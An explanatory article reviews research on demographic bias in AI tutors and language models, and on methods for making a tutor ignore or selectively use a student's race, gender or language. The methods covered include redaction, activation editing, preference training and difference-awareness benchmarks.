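answer in logits = ln (probability of "yes" ÷ probability of "no")

A 50% chance of "yes" is zero logits. Adding 1.34 logits raises it to 79%, and adding 2.49 raises it to 92%. The same addition has much less effect when the chance is already close to 0% or 100%. For example, adding 1.34 logits raises a 99% chance to only 99.7%. The table shows how far the answers were, on average, from the answers to the blind versions.

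| What the model saw | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no instruction about them | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| A request for the answer it would have given without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction moved the model's answers further from the answers it gave without knowing the student's identity. Asking the model to imagine not knowing the identity moved them furthest, even though that request describes the blind condition most exactly.

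These figures don't measure discrimination directly. The blind answers seem to have come from the question without any of these instructions, so part of the larger distance may arise because the added instructions change the answers for every group. The instruction to ignore race and gender did make both models more likely to answer "yes" on average. Such a shift is compatible with output invariance if it is the same for every group.

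By that standard the instructions helped somewhat, but not enough. The differences between groups mostly shrank, but both models still favoured Black people under all three instructions, and Qwen still favoured women under two of them. In some scenarios the bias changed direction. For example, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants for a scholarship by 0.67 logits, but favoured female applicants by 1.95 logits when it was told to answer as if it did not know their gender.

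Both models are now old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better, but the little evidence from education isn't encouraging. Nam and Demszky (2026), in *Mitigating LLM biases toward spurious social contexts using direct preference optimization*, had models rate teachers' lessons from transcripts. GPT-5 rated the same classroom management 0.37 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt described the teacher as experienced rather than inexperienced. With "Only consider information relevant to the task" added to the prompt, the difference was 0.45.

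An instruction that works in a short test can also fail in a longer prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models résumés and instructions against bias. In a simple set-up, the open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify) treated Black and White candidates almost equally. When the researchers added the company's name, location and a description of its culture, the gap in interview rates for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points with the same kind of detail.

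A tutor's prompt is full of such detail, especially after an hour of conversation, so a developer who tests the instruction "ignore the student's race" on a single short letter learns little about what the tutor will do in a real class.

### Asking a copy that never saw the label

Software can start a new conversation that leaves out a student's name, whereas a person can't forget the name on request. Christian and Mazor first tried a partial method. They added a redacted version of the scenario after the original in the same conversation and told the model to consider only the redacted one. Differences by race and gender were no longer detectable. But the answers differed from those given when the model saw only the redacted version, by an average of 3.81 logits for Qwen and 7.25 for GPT-4.1, so the original still seemed to affect the answers.

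They then gave each model a tool that sent a prompt of the model's choosing to a fresh copy of itself and returned the answer. Neither model used the tool reliably. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen called it 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 called it 24% of the time. Both models almost never called it when told not to discriminate.

The models' redactions also left clues to gender. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 never stated either one in the prompts it sent, but a third of those prompts still contained "he" or "she", as did 78% of Qwen's. Sometimes a model sent the facts but left out the question, as if the copy had access to the earlier conversation.

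Christian and Mazor wrote the redactions themselves to find out what a good redaction could achieve, and showed each model the answer its blind copy gave. Both models usually adopted that answer. Their decisions were closer to the blind ones than when they were given no instruction, and no longer differed significantly between groups.

#### How this would work for the letter

Suppose the eighth-grader's letter to the principal now has a third sentence, and the record still lists the student as Hispanic and an English learner:

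> i think everyone should have to do community service. Students who do it get better grades. I translate for my grandmother at the clinic and it taught me to be patient.

The model that has the student's record would write a new prompt containing the assignment and the letter but not the record. A fresh copy of the model would comment on the letter using that prompt, and the first model would pass the comment on to the student. The copy can't respond to the word "Hispanic" in a record it never received. If its comment includes a request for evidence about grades, the student gets that request whatever the record contains.

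The third sentence suggests that the student's family speaks another language, so a thorough redaction would have to change it. Deleting it would remove the only personal evidence in the letter, and the copy might then advise the student to add an example from experience, which the student has already done. Changing it to "I help a relative" would hide the skill that makes the example persuasive. The same difficulty arises with "My brother be helping at the food bank", because a redactor who corrected the grammar would remove what the tutor should explain.

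Christian and Mazor avoid this difficulty by building their scenarios from templates that keep race and gender separate from the facts of the case, so "the Black applicant" can become "the applicant" without affecting the argument for the loan. In a student's essay, however, the same sentence can both reveal the student's identity and make part of the argument.

A comment also gives the first model more room to interfere than a yes-or-no answer. In a second experiment, on disputes such as one between roommates over cleaning, GPT-4.1 adopted its blind copy's verdict 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. A tutor might similarly pass on praise more readily than criticism. The software could prevent this by sending the copy's comment straight to the student, but the design would then be input blindness with an extra redaction step. Whatever the copy can infer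 from the letter will still affect the comment.

### Removing the concept from the model's calculations

To stop a model from using what it has inferred, a developer has to intervene after the model has read the letter. Each layer of a language model represents every word, or piece of a word, as a list of thousands of numbers called activations. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in these numbers. Karvonen and Marks found a direction for race by recording a model's activations on texts about White people and on texts about Black people, averaging each set, and subtracting one average from the other.

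A small invented example shows how the removal works. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the average is (6, 4) for texts about White candidates and (2, 4) for texts about Black candidates. The averages differ only in the first number, so the direction is (1, 0), and the midpoint along it is 4. The edit moves every new activation to that midpoint:

new activation = old activation − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

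For a résumé with the activation (5.5, 7), this gives (5.5, 7) − (5.5 − 4) × (1, 0) = (4, 7). The second number, which might represent programming experience, stays the same. In a real model, the direction usually involves many numbers, and Karvonen and Marks made the edit in every layer and for every word. They did the same for gender.

The edit worked much better than the instructions. In four open-weight models, it cut the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually to below one.

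In the result most relevant to tutoring, Karvonen and Marks used résumés that did not state the candidates' race. They listed some candidates as alumni of Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others as alumni of Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. The models favoured the first group, and the edit largely removed the difference even though the direction had been found in unrelated texts. This suggests that the edit can work when race is inferred as well as when it is stated, whereas redaction would have to delete the college to do the same.

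For most of the models, the method lowered scores on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, by only 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. But it requires access to a model's activations, so a school or a small company that rents a model from OpenAI or Google could not apply it. Karvonen and Marks also tested only two races and two genders, and only yes-or-no decisions about interviews.

Results are less encouraging for written answers, which are what a tutor mostly produces. Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to counteract stereotypes by pushing the models' activations towards the pattern for a user who had given no information. The models then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often when answering questions like the one about the festival. Pushing towards an identity that the user had stated worked well, but that doesn't help a developer who wants the tutor to assume nothing. Karvonen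 and Marks's edit moves activations to a midpoint instead of adding a push, so it may not fail in the same way. Still, this failure shows that good results on yes-or-no answers may not carry over to written ones.

A direction found in one task may also be wrong for another. Shan and Mueller (2026) switched off small components of Gemma-2-9B's activations that were linked to race and gender. This reduced stereotypes about professions without harming the model's ability to recognise names. In tasks about education, switching off components chosen by the same method increased bias overall, and another selection method worked better. They conclude that bias comes from task-specific mechanisms. If so, a developer would have to find and test the edit on comments about student work.

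#### What a single direction leaves behind

Even a perfect edit along one direction can leave the attribute recoverable. Suppose that some number in the activations is always −2 or 2 for one group and −1 or 1 for the other, and that both groups average zero. The difference between the averages is then zero, so it gives no direction to remove. But squaring the number gives 4 for the first group and 1 for the second, which identifies the group every time. A language model can do this kind of calculation.

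Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use two small networks to remove information about a person's gender from an activation. The encoder turns the activation into a new list of numbers, and the decoder has to rebuild the original activation from that list and the person's gender. Since the decoder gets the gender separately, the list doesn't need to contain it, and the training penalises any statistical dependence between the list and the gender. The list has to keep the rest of the information, because otherwise the decoder could not rebuild the activation.

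They tested the method on short biographies, using activations from BERT, an older language model. After the erasure, new classifiers could identify a person's gender only about 56% of the time, which is close to chance. They could still pick the person's profession from a list of 28 about 74% of the time, compared with about 61% when the best earlier method was used to erase gender to a similar level.

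The mathematical guarantee assumes that everything worth keeping is statistically independent of the attribute, which is often untrue of a student's essay. The sentence about the clinic both supports the letter's argument and indicates the family's language, so no method can remove every trace of the language and keep all of the evidence. In the researchers' simulations, small departures from independence caused only small losses, but nobody has measured how large the departure is in student writing. The researchers also acknowledge that real training may not reach the ideal conditions, and that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee".

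Their tests on race show how this could go wrong for a tutor. The race labels came from the dialect of tweets, not from the writers' own accounts, so erasing "race" meant erasing signs of dialect. A tutor that lost those signs might no longer recognise that "be helping" means helping regularly. Simai and colleagues measured only what classifiers could recover after race was erased, and did not have a model comment on anyone's writing.

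### Training the model to answer as if the label were absent

Nam and Demszky changed the model itself. For each lesson transcript, the model writes one assessment from the transcript alone and another after seeing an irrelevant statement about the teacher's experience. The researchers then show the model the statement and train it to prefer the first assessment. Nobody has to label either assessment as biased, because the model's own first assessment is the target.

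The method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses. DPO makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, but both can become less probable in absolute terms. If the preferred response falls from 1% to 0.5% and the rejected one from 1% to 0.01%, the training objective still improves, and the model may end up writing something else entirely.

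That seems to have happened in five of eight runs with simpler versions of DPO, where the model ended up giving every lesson the same score. Such scores reflect neither the teacher's experience nor the teaching. Nam and Demszky prevented this by training the model on experts' scores at the same time.

They report that, on average across four small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, bias fell by 84% and accuracy rose by 52%. However, the 84% matches the results for statements about teaching experience, the kind used in training. Most of the gain in accuracy came from one model, whose correlation with the experts' ratings rose from 0.08 to 0.21. In the other three, the correlation rose by only 0.02 or 0.03.

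The training carried over well to statements about the teachers' degrees and certificates. The results for race and gender were mixed, though Nam and Demszky say that the training worked less well there. The difference between ratings of a "White Woman" and members of minority groups nearly disappeared in three of the models but rose from 0.11 to 0.24 points in the fourth. A developer who cared about race would do better to include it in the training than to rely on the training carrying over.

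For the letter, the method would label the comment written without the record as preferred and the comment written after "The student is Hispanic" as rejected. If the first comment asks for evidence about grades and the second only corrects the "i", the model learns to ask for evidence with or without the record.

But letters don't come with expert comments the way lessons come with expert scores, so a developer would need teachers to write or rate enough comments to keep the tutor from becoming uniformly bland. The comment on the clean prompt may also be a poor training target. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, comments to a student with no description already tended towards correction, and this training would teach the model to write that way for everyone.

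The clean prompt still contains the sentence about the clinic. If the model infers from it that the student is Hispanic and comments differently as a result, the training will preserve that difference as part of the preferred response. The training would also discourage the comparison between "I" and "yo", which depends on the record and would help this student, unless the developer could exempt cases where an attribute matters.

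## Can a model learn when a student attribute matters?

A model can learn this to some extent, provided that people first sort the cases where an attribute matters from those where it doesn't. A good tutor might need to ignore a student's race but use the fact that the student speaks Spanish, so withholding or erasing everything in the record would remove useful information. Selective awareness instead means letting an attribute change the reply in some cases and not in others. Current models do this unreliably, and instructions to be unbiased often make them worse. Training works better, but almost none of that training has involved teaching.

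### Testing whether a model knows when groups differ

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 37 fairness benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and finds that 32 reward blindness, counting any difference in how a model treats groups as a fault. The paper's own benchmark measures difference awareness, a model's ability to treat groups differently where the context calls for it. The paper also distinguishes descriptive, normative and correlation tests.

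A descriptive question has a factual answer. Suppose a tester asks who has a right under American federal law to get help learning English at a public school: a student the school has identified as an English learner, a student who speaks only English, or both. The answer is the English learner, and a model that answers "both" in order to be fair is wrong.

The answer to a normative question depends on values. One such question is whether a tutor should make a special effort to interest girls in physics, or boys, or neither. People who think underrepresentation justifies extra encouragement will choose girls, while people who think everyone should get the same encouragement will choose neither. Whoever writes the test has to pick one of these values before marking the answers.

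A correlation test measures associations. For example, a tester might have a model complete "The girl asked the tutor for help with" and the same sentence about a boy, and count how often each child gets physics. The sentence doesn't indicate whether the model should describe real classrooms or ideal ones, so no completion is right or wrong. Wang and colleagues left such tests out for this reason and built eight scenarios of the other two kinds.

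| Kind | Scenario | What the model has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Religion | Which of two countries has a larger share of some religion |
| Descriptive | Occupation | Which group is overrepresented in a job |
| Descriptive | Law | When American law allows or requires different treatment |
| Descriptive | Asylum | Which religious group has the better claim to asylum from a country |
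| Normative | Assumptions | Which of two assumptions about people is more harmful |
| Normative | Offensive phrases | Which of two phrases is more harmful |
| Normative | Affirmative action | Which group, if any, needs extra effort to increase its numbers in a job |
| Normative | Cultural appropriation | Who, if anyone, should avoid a costume or take part in a cultural event |

Each scenario has 2,000 questions, for a total of 16,000. The correct answer singles out one group in half of the questions and treats both groups alike in the other half. Many questions are rewordings of one another. For example, the 1,000 legal questions in each half come from only 66 situations.

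The benchmark has two measures:

difference awareness = correct group chosen ÷ all questions that call for a difference

contextual awareness = correct group chosen ÷ (correct group chosen + groups wrongly treated differently)

The last term counts only questions that call for equal treatment. If a model picks the correct group in 400 of the 1,000 questions that call for different treatment, its difference awareness is 0.40. If it also singles out a group in 100 of the other 1,000 questions, its contextual awareness is 400 ÷ (400 + 100) = 0.80. Random guessing would score about 0.33 on both measures. A model that always favoured the less advantaged group could score 1.00 on difference awareness but only 0.50 on contextual awareness.

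Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two older fairness benchmarks, but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a general academic exam, had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

The researchers then tried four debiasing prompts, such as a request to avoid stereotypes, on three of the larger models. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, most of all on questions of value. Some correct factual answers also became wrong. For example, when asked to be fair, a model that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was. Asylum was the exception, perhaps because the prompts led the models to choose one group where they had previously refused both.

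Prompts that encouraged the models to notice differences had the opposite fault: they raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness. Wang and colleagues conclude that no single prompt is likely to tell a model when a difference is appropriate. This suggests that instructing a tutor to "treat all students the same" or to "adapt to each student's identity" would not be enough.

### Do newer models do better?

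The same problem appears in models from 2026. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, the normative questions. They suspect that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is an easier rule to apply. So they have the model first decide whether equal treatment or group difference should govern the case, and then answer the question.

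The two-step prompt produced the highest difference awareness of five methods in 28 of 40 combinations of model and scenario. GPT-5.6 Luna's results on affirmative action suggest a less favorable explanation for this than the paper's theory, although the count appears to support the theory strongly. The last column of the table can be calculated from the model's difference awareness and overall accuracy.

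| Method | Correct when a difference is warranted | Correct when equal treatment is warranted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 77% | 44% |
| Asking again, usually with a request to avoid bias | 25% | 91% |
| Two-step prompt | 90% | 14% |
| Two-step prompt with the correct first step supplied | 92% | 80% |

The request to avoid bias and the two-step prompt each raised the model's score in one column and lowered it in the other. In the first step of the two-step prompt, the model chose "difference" for 97% of the questions, although only half called for it, so it had mostly replaced one blanket rule with another. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct first step, the model did well on both halves, so its main difficulty in this scenario was deciding which questions called for "difference".

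Correct sorting didn't help everywhere. On questions about harmful assumptions and offensive phrases, giving the models the right or wrong first step often made little difference to their final answers. The marking of these questions is also debatable. GPT-5.6 Luna chose the assumption rated more harmful by the benchmark only 17% of the time, but someone who thinks both assumptions are equally harmful would not call that a failure. The models also had to answer with a single letter and no explanation, which a tutor doesn't have to do.

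Training can also raise the scores. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) increased a small Llama model's accuracy on such questions from 39.0% to 68.8%. They found that more accurate answers can come with more harmful explanations, a problem they call harm drift, and added a stage of training to repair it. Harm drift would matter a great deal in tutoring, because the explanation is most of what the student reads.

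All these scores depend on the layout of the question. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 22 layouts, with five runs of each. The layouts varied in how the answer choices appeared and whether the model gave its answer before or after its reasons. In the median case, layout accounted for 90% of the variation in a model's difference awareness on a given set of questions. That figure compares layout only with chance variation between runs, so it could be high even if the scores barely moved. But changing the layout also changed the models' ranking, so a school could not safely choose a tutor by its rank on this benchmark.

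### Training a model to ignore an attribute only where it is irrelevant

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies open-ended answers, which are much closer to a tutor's comments. Counterfactual invariance means that an answer does not depend on features of the prompt that are irrelevant to the request. Unlike general output invariance, it allows the answer to depend on relevant features.

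Two good answers rarely use the same words, so the definition compares what the answers do. If x and x′ are the two prompts in a counterfactual pair, then for every kind of behaviour h:

probability of h given x ≈ probability of h given x′

"Behaviour" here includes the answer's conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. If 70% of a model's comments on the letter about community service include a request for evidence when the prompt describes a girl, about 70% should include one when it describes a boy. The pronouns and phrasing may differ.

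#### Sorting the prompts

The researchers took requests from four public collections, covering health advice, general questions and facts about public figures. A language model, Kimi K2.5, turned them into 2,582 pairs of requests that differ only in race (Black or White) or gender (female or male). Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then labelled each pair using a policy the researchers had developed with domain experts.

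| Label | Pairs | What the two answers should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Give the same advice in the same tone | Cooking instructions |
| Dependent | 379 | Use the demographic fact | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either of the above | Advice before a blind date |

They also kept 725 prompts that did not involve a person, to check that the model remained generally helpful.

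#### Why ordinary training widened the gaps

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers and a reward model scores them. The reward model is a separate program that has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. Demir and colleagues used a common method called GRPO, which samples 16 answers to each prompt and gives each one credit relative to the others:

credit = (reward − average reward for this prompt) ÷ standard deviation for this prompt

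Answers with positive credit become more likely. Here is an invented example with two comments on the letter.

| Comment | Reward if the prompt describes a boy | Reward if it describes a girl |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for evidence about grades | 12 | 9 |
| Praises the writer's warmth | 11 | 10 |

The average is 11.5 for the boy and 9.5 for the girl, so the question about evidence gets positive credit for the boy and the praise gets positive credit for the girl. Training then makes the two sets of comments more different, and GRPO doesn't correct this because it never compares the prompts with each other.

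Demir and colleagues found such preferences in a real reward model by having it score identical answers under both versions of a prompt. On average, it scored the same answer 0.243 points higher when the prompt mentioned a White person instead of a Black one, and 0.236 points higher for a man than for a woman. A constant preference of this kind does no harm in GRPO, because it raises each answer's score and the average subtracted from it by the same amount. But the reward model also gave higher scores to answers that the model being trained as a tutor had written for the group named in the prompt, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. Subtracting the average doesn't remove that preference, so it rewards the tutor for tailoring its answers to the group.

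#### Why the scores need a common prompt

It may seem natural to fix this by making the average rewards for boys and girls equal. In the example they are 11.5 and 9.5, which might suggest that boys get better comments. But a reward model learns only from choices between answers to the same prompt:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Adding two points to every reward under the boy's prompt would leave these probabilities unchanged, so the gap between 11.5 and 9.5 may reflect only an arbitrary difference in scale.

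Demir and colleagues solve this by scoring both sets of answers under one prompt. A simple program takes the answers written for the boy and changes words such as "he" to "she". The reward model then scores them under the girl's prompt, next to the answers written for the girl. The same thing happens in the other direction, and training reduces a penalty:

penalty = ½ (gap under the girl's prompt)² + ½ (gap under the boy's prompt)²

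Suppose the model asks boys for evidence and praises girls. Under the girl's prompt, the reward model gives the comments written for her a 10 and those written for the boy a 9. Under the boy's prompt, it gives his comments a 12 and hers an 11. Both gaps are 1, so the penalty is ½ + ½ = 1. If the model instead asked both students for evidence, both sets of comments would score 9 under the girl's prompt and 12 under the boy's. The penalty would be zero, even though the reward model still gives higher scores under the boy's prompt.

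The penalty would also be zero if both students got only praise, so it cannot ensure that the comments are good. It also doesn't guarantee that the two students get similar comments. If the reward model gave praise and the question about evidence the same score, a tutor could keep giving one to girls and the other to boys without any penalty. A developer would need a reward model that scores these comments differently.

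The researchers also tried three simpler objectives:

- Response Matching penalises the model for predicting different next words under the two prompts. The paired answers began alike but drifted apart, and the model inserted short remarks about the person's group.
- Reward Symmetrization gives each answer the average of its scores under both prompts. An answer that scores 10 and 2 still beats one that scores 5 and 5, and the model added whole paragraphs about gender or race.
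- Reward Expectation Matching compares the two raw averages, despite the problem of scale. Some answers still had different substance for different groups.

#### What the training achieved

All the runs started from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model first trained on 10,000 prompts that made no reference to people. After 1,000 steps of ordinary GRPO, its answers were more helpful, but LLM judges scored it lowest of all the methods on all four criteria: the same substance, the same assumed ability, the same tone, and no unrequested remarks about identity. Scoring under a common prompt gave the best overall result and improved helpfulness about as much as ordinary GRPO.

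One sample request asked for an assignment to assess a student's ability to create and interpret charts of political data. After ordinary training, the model justified the male student's assignment with "STEM/tech career readiness" and the female student's with opportunities to "showcase creativity and problem-solving". With the common prompt, both students got a two-week assignment without such remarks. The judges scored this pair 86 out of 100 after ordinary training and 100 with the new method. For a request about choosing a grandmother's Medicare plan, the scores were 47 and 95. These are selected examples, and the three judges agreed only modestly after correcting for chance (0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement).

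None of the methods fully prevented the drift. At the start, the reward model gave nearly the same scores to answers written for a group and reworded answers written for the other group. By the end, even with the best method, it scored the answers written for the group 0.41 to 0.97 points higher.

A separate experiment tested whether the model could still adapt where it should. It included dependent pairs but applied the penalty only to invariant pairs. The judged quality of the dependent answers stayed close to its starting level with the penalty but fell under ordinary training. Both models used relevant demographic facts about the same amount.

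Multiple-choice tests gave a less favourable result. On questions from Wang and colleagues' benchmark that require distinguishing between groups, the model with the penalty answered fewer correctly than the ordinarily trained model. In yes-or-no decisions such as approving a loan, the gap between groups grew as much as it did under ordinary training. The model still adapted fairly well in written answers, which are what a tutor produces. But the training covered only two races and two genders, and a tutor would also have to deal with language, disability and past achievement.

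### Can bias be removed without removing knowledge?

A developer who switches off a stereotype inside a model would still want the model to recognise who people are. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) switched off internal components of Gemma-2-9B and measured the effects on both stereotyping and recognition. They found the components with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many smaller parts, and switched off those that influenced the model when it matched names to a race or gender.

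For gender, stereotyping of occupations fell by 6.1% and accuracy on names rose by 0.8%. For race, stereotyping fell by 34.2% and accuracy on names fell by 2.1%. So bias and knowledge are at least partly separable, although the gender result is small. The measure of bias was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's guesses match a reference distribution:

divergence = sum over groups of (model's share × ln (model's share ÷ reference share))

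If a model assigned an occupation to women 90% of the time and the reference was an equal split, the divergence would be 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.37. Reducing that by 6.1% would only lower the share assigned to women to about 89%.

In the education task, the same method raised the bias by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "bachelor's degree" for occupations that had previously received varied answers. Choosing components by their correlation with the labels reduced the bias by about 31%. A tutor debiased with the wrong method might similarly start giving every student the same comment.

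Choosing a reference distribution means judging which differences are legitimate. Shan and Mueller used an equal split for race and gender but American employment statistics for education. If they had used employment statistics for gender too, a model that associated nursing with women would have looked much less biased.

### Reacting to the wrong details

Selective awareness also requires a model to ignore facts unrelated to identity. In *Learning Context*, Liu, Bradford and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to choose three teaching strategies for Maya, an invented college student anxious about calculus. The model tended to choose strategies such as worked examples when it had no profile of Maya, but it chose "foster growth mindset" every time it was given one.

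The researchers then removed one fact at a time and used total variation distance to measure how much the choices shifted. A distance of 0.27 means that 27% of the choices would have to change to turn one set into the other.

| Fact removed from the profile | Shift in the strategies chosen |
|---|---|
| How much the student values the task | 0.287 |
| A favourite hobby | 0.273 |
| Confidence in being able to succeed | 0.207 |
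| Ability to keep up effort | 0.080 |

The hobby had a larger effect than the student's confidence, and over three times the effect of the ability to keep working, even though a tutor would surely want to know about that ability. The demonstration was small, and Liu and colleagues report no comparison between two runs with the same profile, so chance may explain part of each shift. A hobby can sometimes be relevant, and a tutor could reasonably use a student's rock collection in an example about density, but the collection is no reason to replace worked examples with encouragement.

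More capable models are not necessarily better at ignoring such details. In Nam and Demszky's study of lesson ratings, larger models generally agreed with experts more closely than small ones did, but information about the teacher often changed the larger models' ratings more. When the description of the teacher's formal education changed, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rating of instructional support for the same lesson changed by 1.48 points out of seven. Nam and Demszky suggest that the ability to pick up useful context may also make a model more responsive to misleading context.

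### Someone has to label the differences

A model can't learn from these methods which differences are fair, because somebody has to decide that beforehand for each method. Demir and colleagues call their labels "contestable normative claims" and plan to release the prompt pairs without the rubrics or the division of the data, so as not to present their judgements as the truth. Wang and colleagues likewise let users choose the normative scenarios whose values they share.

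Teaching has no agreed set of labels for when a student attribute should matter. A developer could write thousands of counterfactual pairs about students, but would still have to decide whether describing a student as "unmotivated" should change a comment on their essay, and two experienced teachers might well disagree.

A single label for each pair would also be too coarse. If one prompt describes the letter's author as an English learner who speaks Spanish and the other does not, the question about evidence should arguably be invariant, while the note about the capital "I" should be dependent. Labelling the pair "invariant" would train the tutor to drop the comparison with "yo". If the pair were labelled "dependent", the penalty would not apply to any part of the comment, so the tutor could drop the question about evidence. The developer would need a label for each part of a comment, and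 teachers would have to agree on those labels too.

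## What should a tutor do differently once it knows something about a student?

A tutor should usually change how it helps a student, but not what it asks of them. A student who has never had to support a claim may need the question about grades in smaller steps, and one who reads Spanish better than English may want it in Spanish, but both should get the same question. Developers can't rely on a model to make this distinction. Tan and colleagues write that the challenge is "defining the appropriate pedagogical model behavior that follows" from a fact about a student.

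### Four tests for a justified difference

A tutor should treat a student differently because of an attribute only if the difference passes all of these tests:

1. The evidence test: there is good reason to believe that the attribute changes what helps the student learn.
2. The directness test: the tutor has no more direct measure of the same need and can't easily get one.
3. The same-goal test: the aim of the task and the standard for meeting it stay the same, and only the means change.
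4. The refusal test: the student can see the difference and turn it down.

#### Evidence, and the failure of learning styles

Matching lessons to students' learning styles doesn't work. For decades, teachers were told that some students are visual learners, some auditory and some kinaesthetic (they learn by moving and handling things), and that each kind should get lessons in the matching form. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, an article for teachers, calls this theory "thoroughly debunked" and adds that most advice to sort students and teach each group differently lacks good research support.

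One reason the theory lasted is that weak tests seem to confirm it. In this invented example, the numbers are average scores on the same exam:

| | Taught with diagrams | Taught with text |
|---|---|---|
| "Visual" learners | 80 | 70 |
| "Verbal" learners | 75 | 65 |

If visual and verbal learners both do better with diagrams, a school should give everyone diagrams instead of sorting students by learning style. Harold Pashler and colleagues argued in *Learning Styles: Concepts and Evidence* (2008) that the theory of learning styles is supported only if the best method for one group is not the best for the other. They found very few studies with a design that could show this, and several of those contradicted the theory.

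A language model could easily repeat the mistake, since its training text presumably includes plenty of advice about visual learners and some students will describe themselves that way.

Requiring a crossover experiment for every difference would be too strict, though. A developer doesn't need a trial to know that a deaf student can't use an audio clip without captions. The evidence required should depend on how obvious the link is between the attribute and the need, and on how much harm a wrong guess would do. An unwanted comparison with Spanish wastes ten seconds, but if the tutor leaves out a question about evidence, the student could miss the main lesson of the assignment.

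#### Better measures

The argument for using direct measures rather than race and gender also applies to other labels. *Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects* (2026), a guide for medical teachers, recommends judging trainees by their stage of development, not just by their year or generation.

A tutor can infer some student attributes from conversation more reliably than others. In the *Learning Context* paper, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write 35 conversations between a tutor and a student with a given profile, then asked a second model to work out the profile from the conversation alone. It identified the student's misconception 91.4% of the time and anxiety every time, but language proficiency only 60% of the time. Real students would be harder to read, because GPT-5.1 had instructions to make these traits show. Still, the pilot suggests that a tutor doesn't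 need to be told a student's misconceptions in advance but should ask about language proficiency.

A tutor can start from a label if it has nothing else, but should drop it once there is work to look at.

#### Fixed goals and the right to refuse

The same-goal test rules out a recurring pattern in the audits, in which adding a label changes a request for better reasoning into a request for better spelling. Some students do need different goals, such as a student with a severe intellectual disability, who may follow an individual curriculum. But teachers and the family should set those goals, and the tutor should follow them rather than infer lower ones from a diagnosis.

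The refusal test protects students from errors in their profiles as well as from unwanted help. If the tutor writes, "I compared this with Spanish because your profile lists it as your home language", a student who speaks Portuguese at home can correct the profile.

Students also refuse things that are good for them. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which half of 885 students switched off a tutor's guardrails when given the option. Those guardrails applied to everyone, whereas the refusal test covers only differences that the tutor makes because of a student's attribute. A student who refuses such a difference still gets the ordinary comment, including its question about evidence.

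### How the tests compare with three moral theories

Other researchers have started from moral philosophy. Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, studied models that infer a user's background from the wording of a question and adjust the answer to fit. They propose judging each use by questions drawn from three schools of thought:

- Consequentialism: does the adjusted answer do more good, for whom, and over what period?
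- Deontology: does using the person's background break any law or regulation?
- Contractualism: do people agree, after discussion, that the adjustment is acceptable, and have users been told and asked for consent?

The consequentialist question overlaps with the evidence test. Asking over what period the consequences are counted is useful, because praise can please a student today and leave the essay no better next month. But the consequentialist question doesn't set a fixed goal, so if an easier assignment would make a student happier, a calculation that counted satisfaction might favour lowering the standard.

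Deontologists such as Kant were concerned with what people owe one another, whatever the law permits, so treating deontology as a matter of law leaves out most of it. A tutor could obey every law and still assume that a Hispanic student writes poor English. The same-goal test expresses one duty that a tutor owes students, which is to expect as much of one as of another.

Notice and consent are close to the refusal test. Community agreement is a weaker safeguard, because a majority might accept an adjustment that harms a few students. Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which Jin and colleagues cite, a principle is acceptable only if no one could reasonably reject it. Letting each student refuse an adjustment is closer to that standard than a vote.

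The three questions don't cover whether a better measure exists, which matters even in the case that Jin and colleagues consider beneficial. A user asks, "What color is a football?" The spelling suggests that the user is American, so the model answers "brown". But the user may be a British student whose computer changes "colour" to "color". Jin and colleagues give an answer that needs no guess: an American football is brown, and a soccer ball is usually black and white. By the directness test, a tutor should give that answer or ask which ball the student means.

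### Prior knowledge

No fact about a student gives a tutor better reason to change its teaching than what the student already knows about the task. Help that benefits beginners often does less for advanced students, and sometimes makes them learn less than they would without it. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect.

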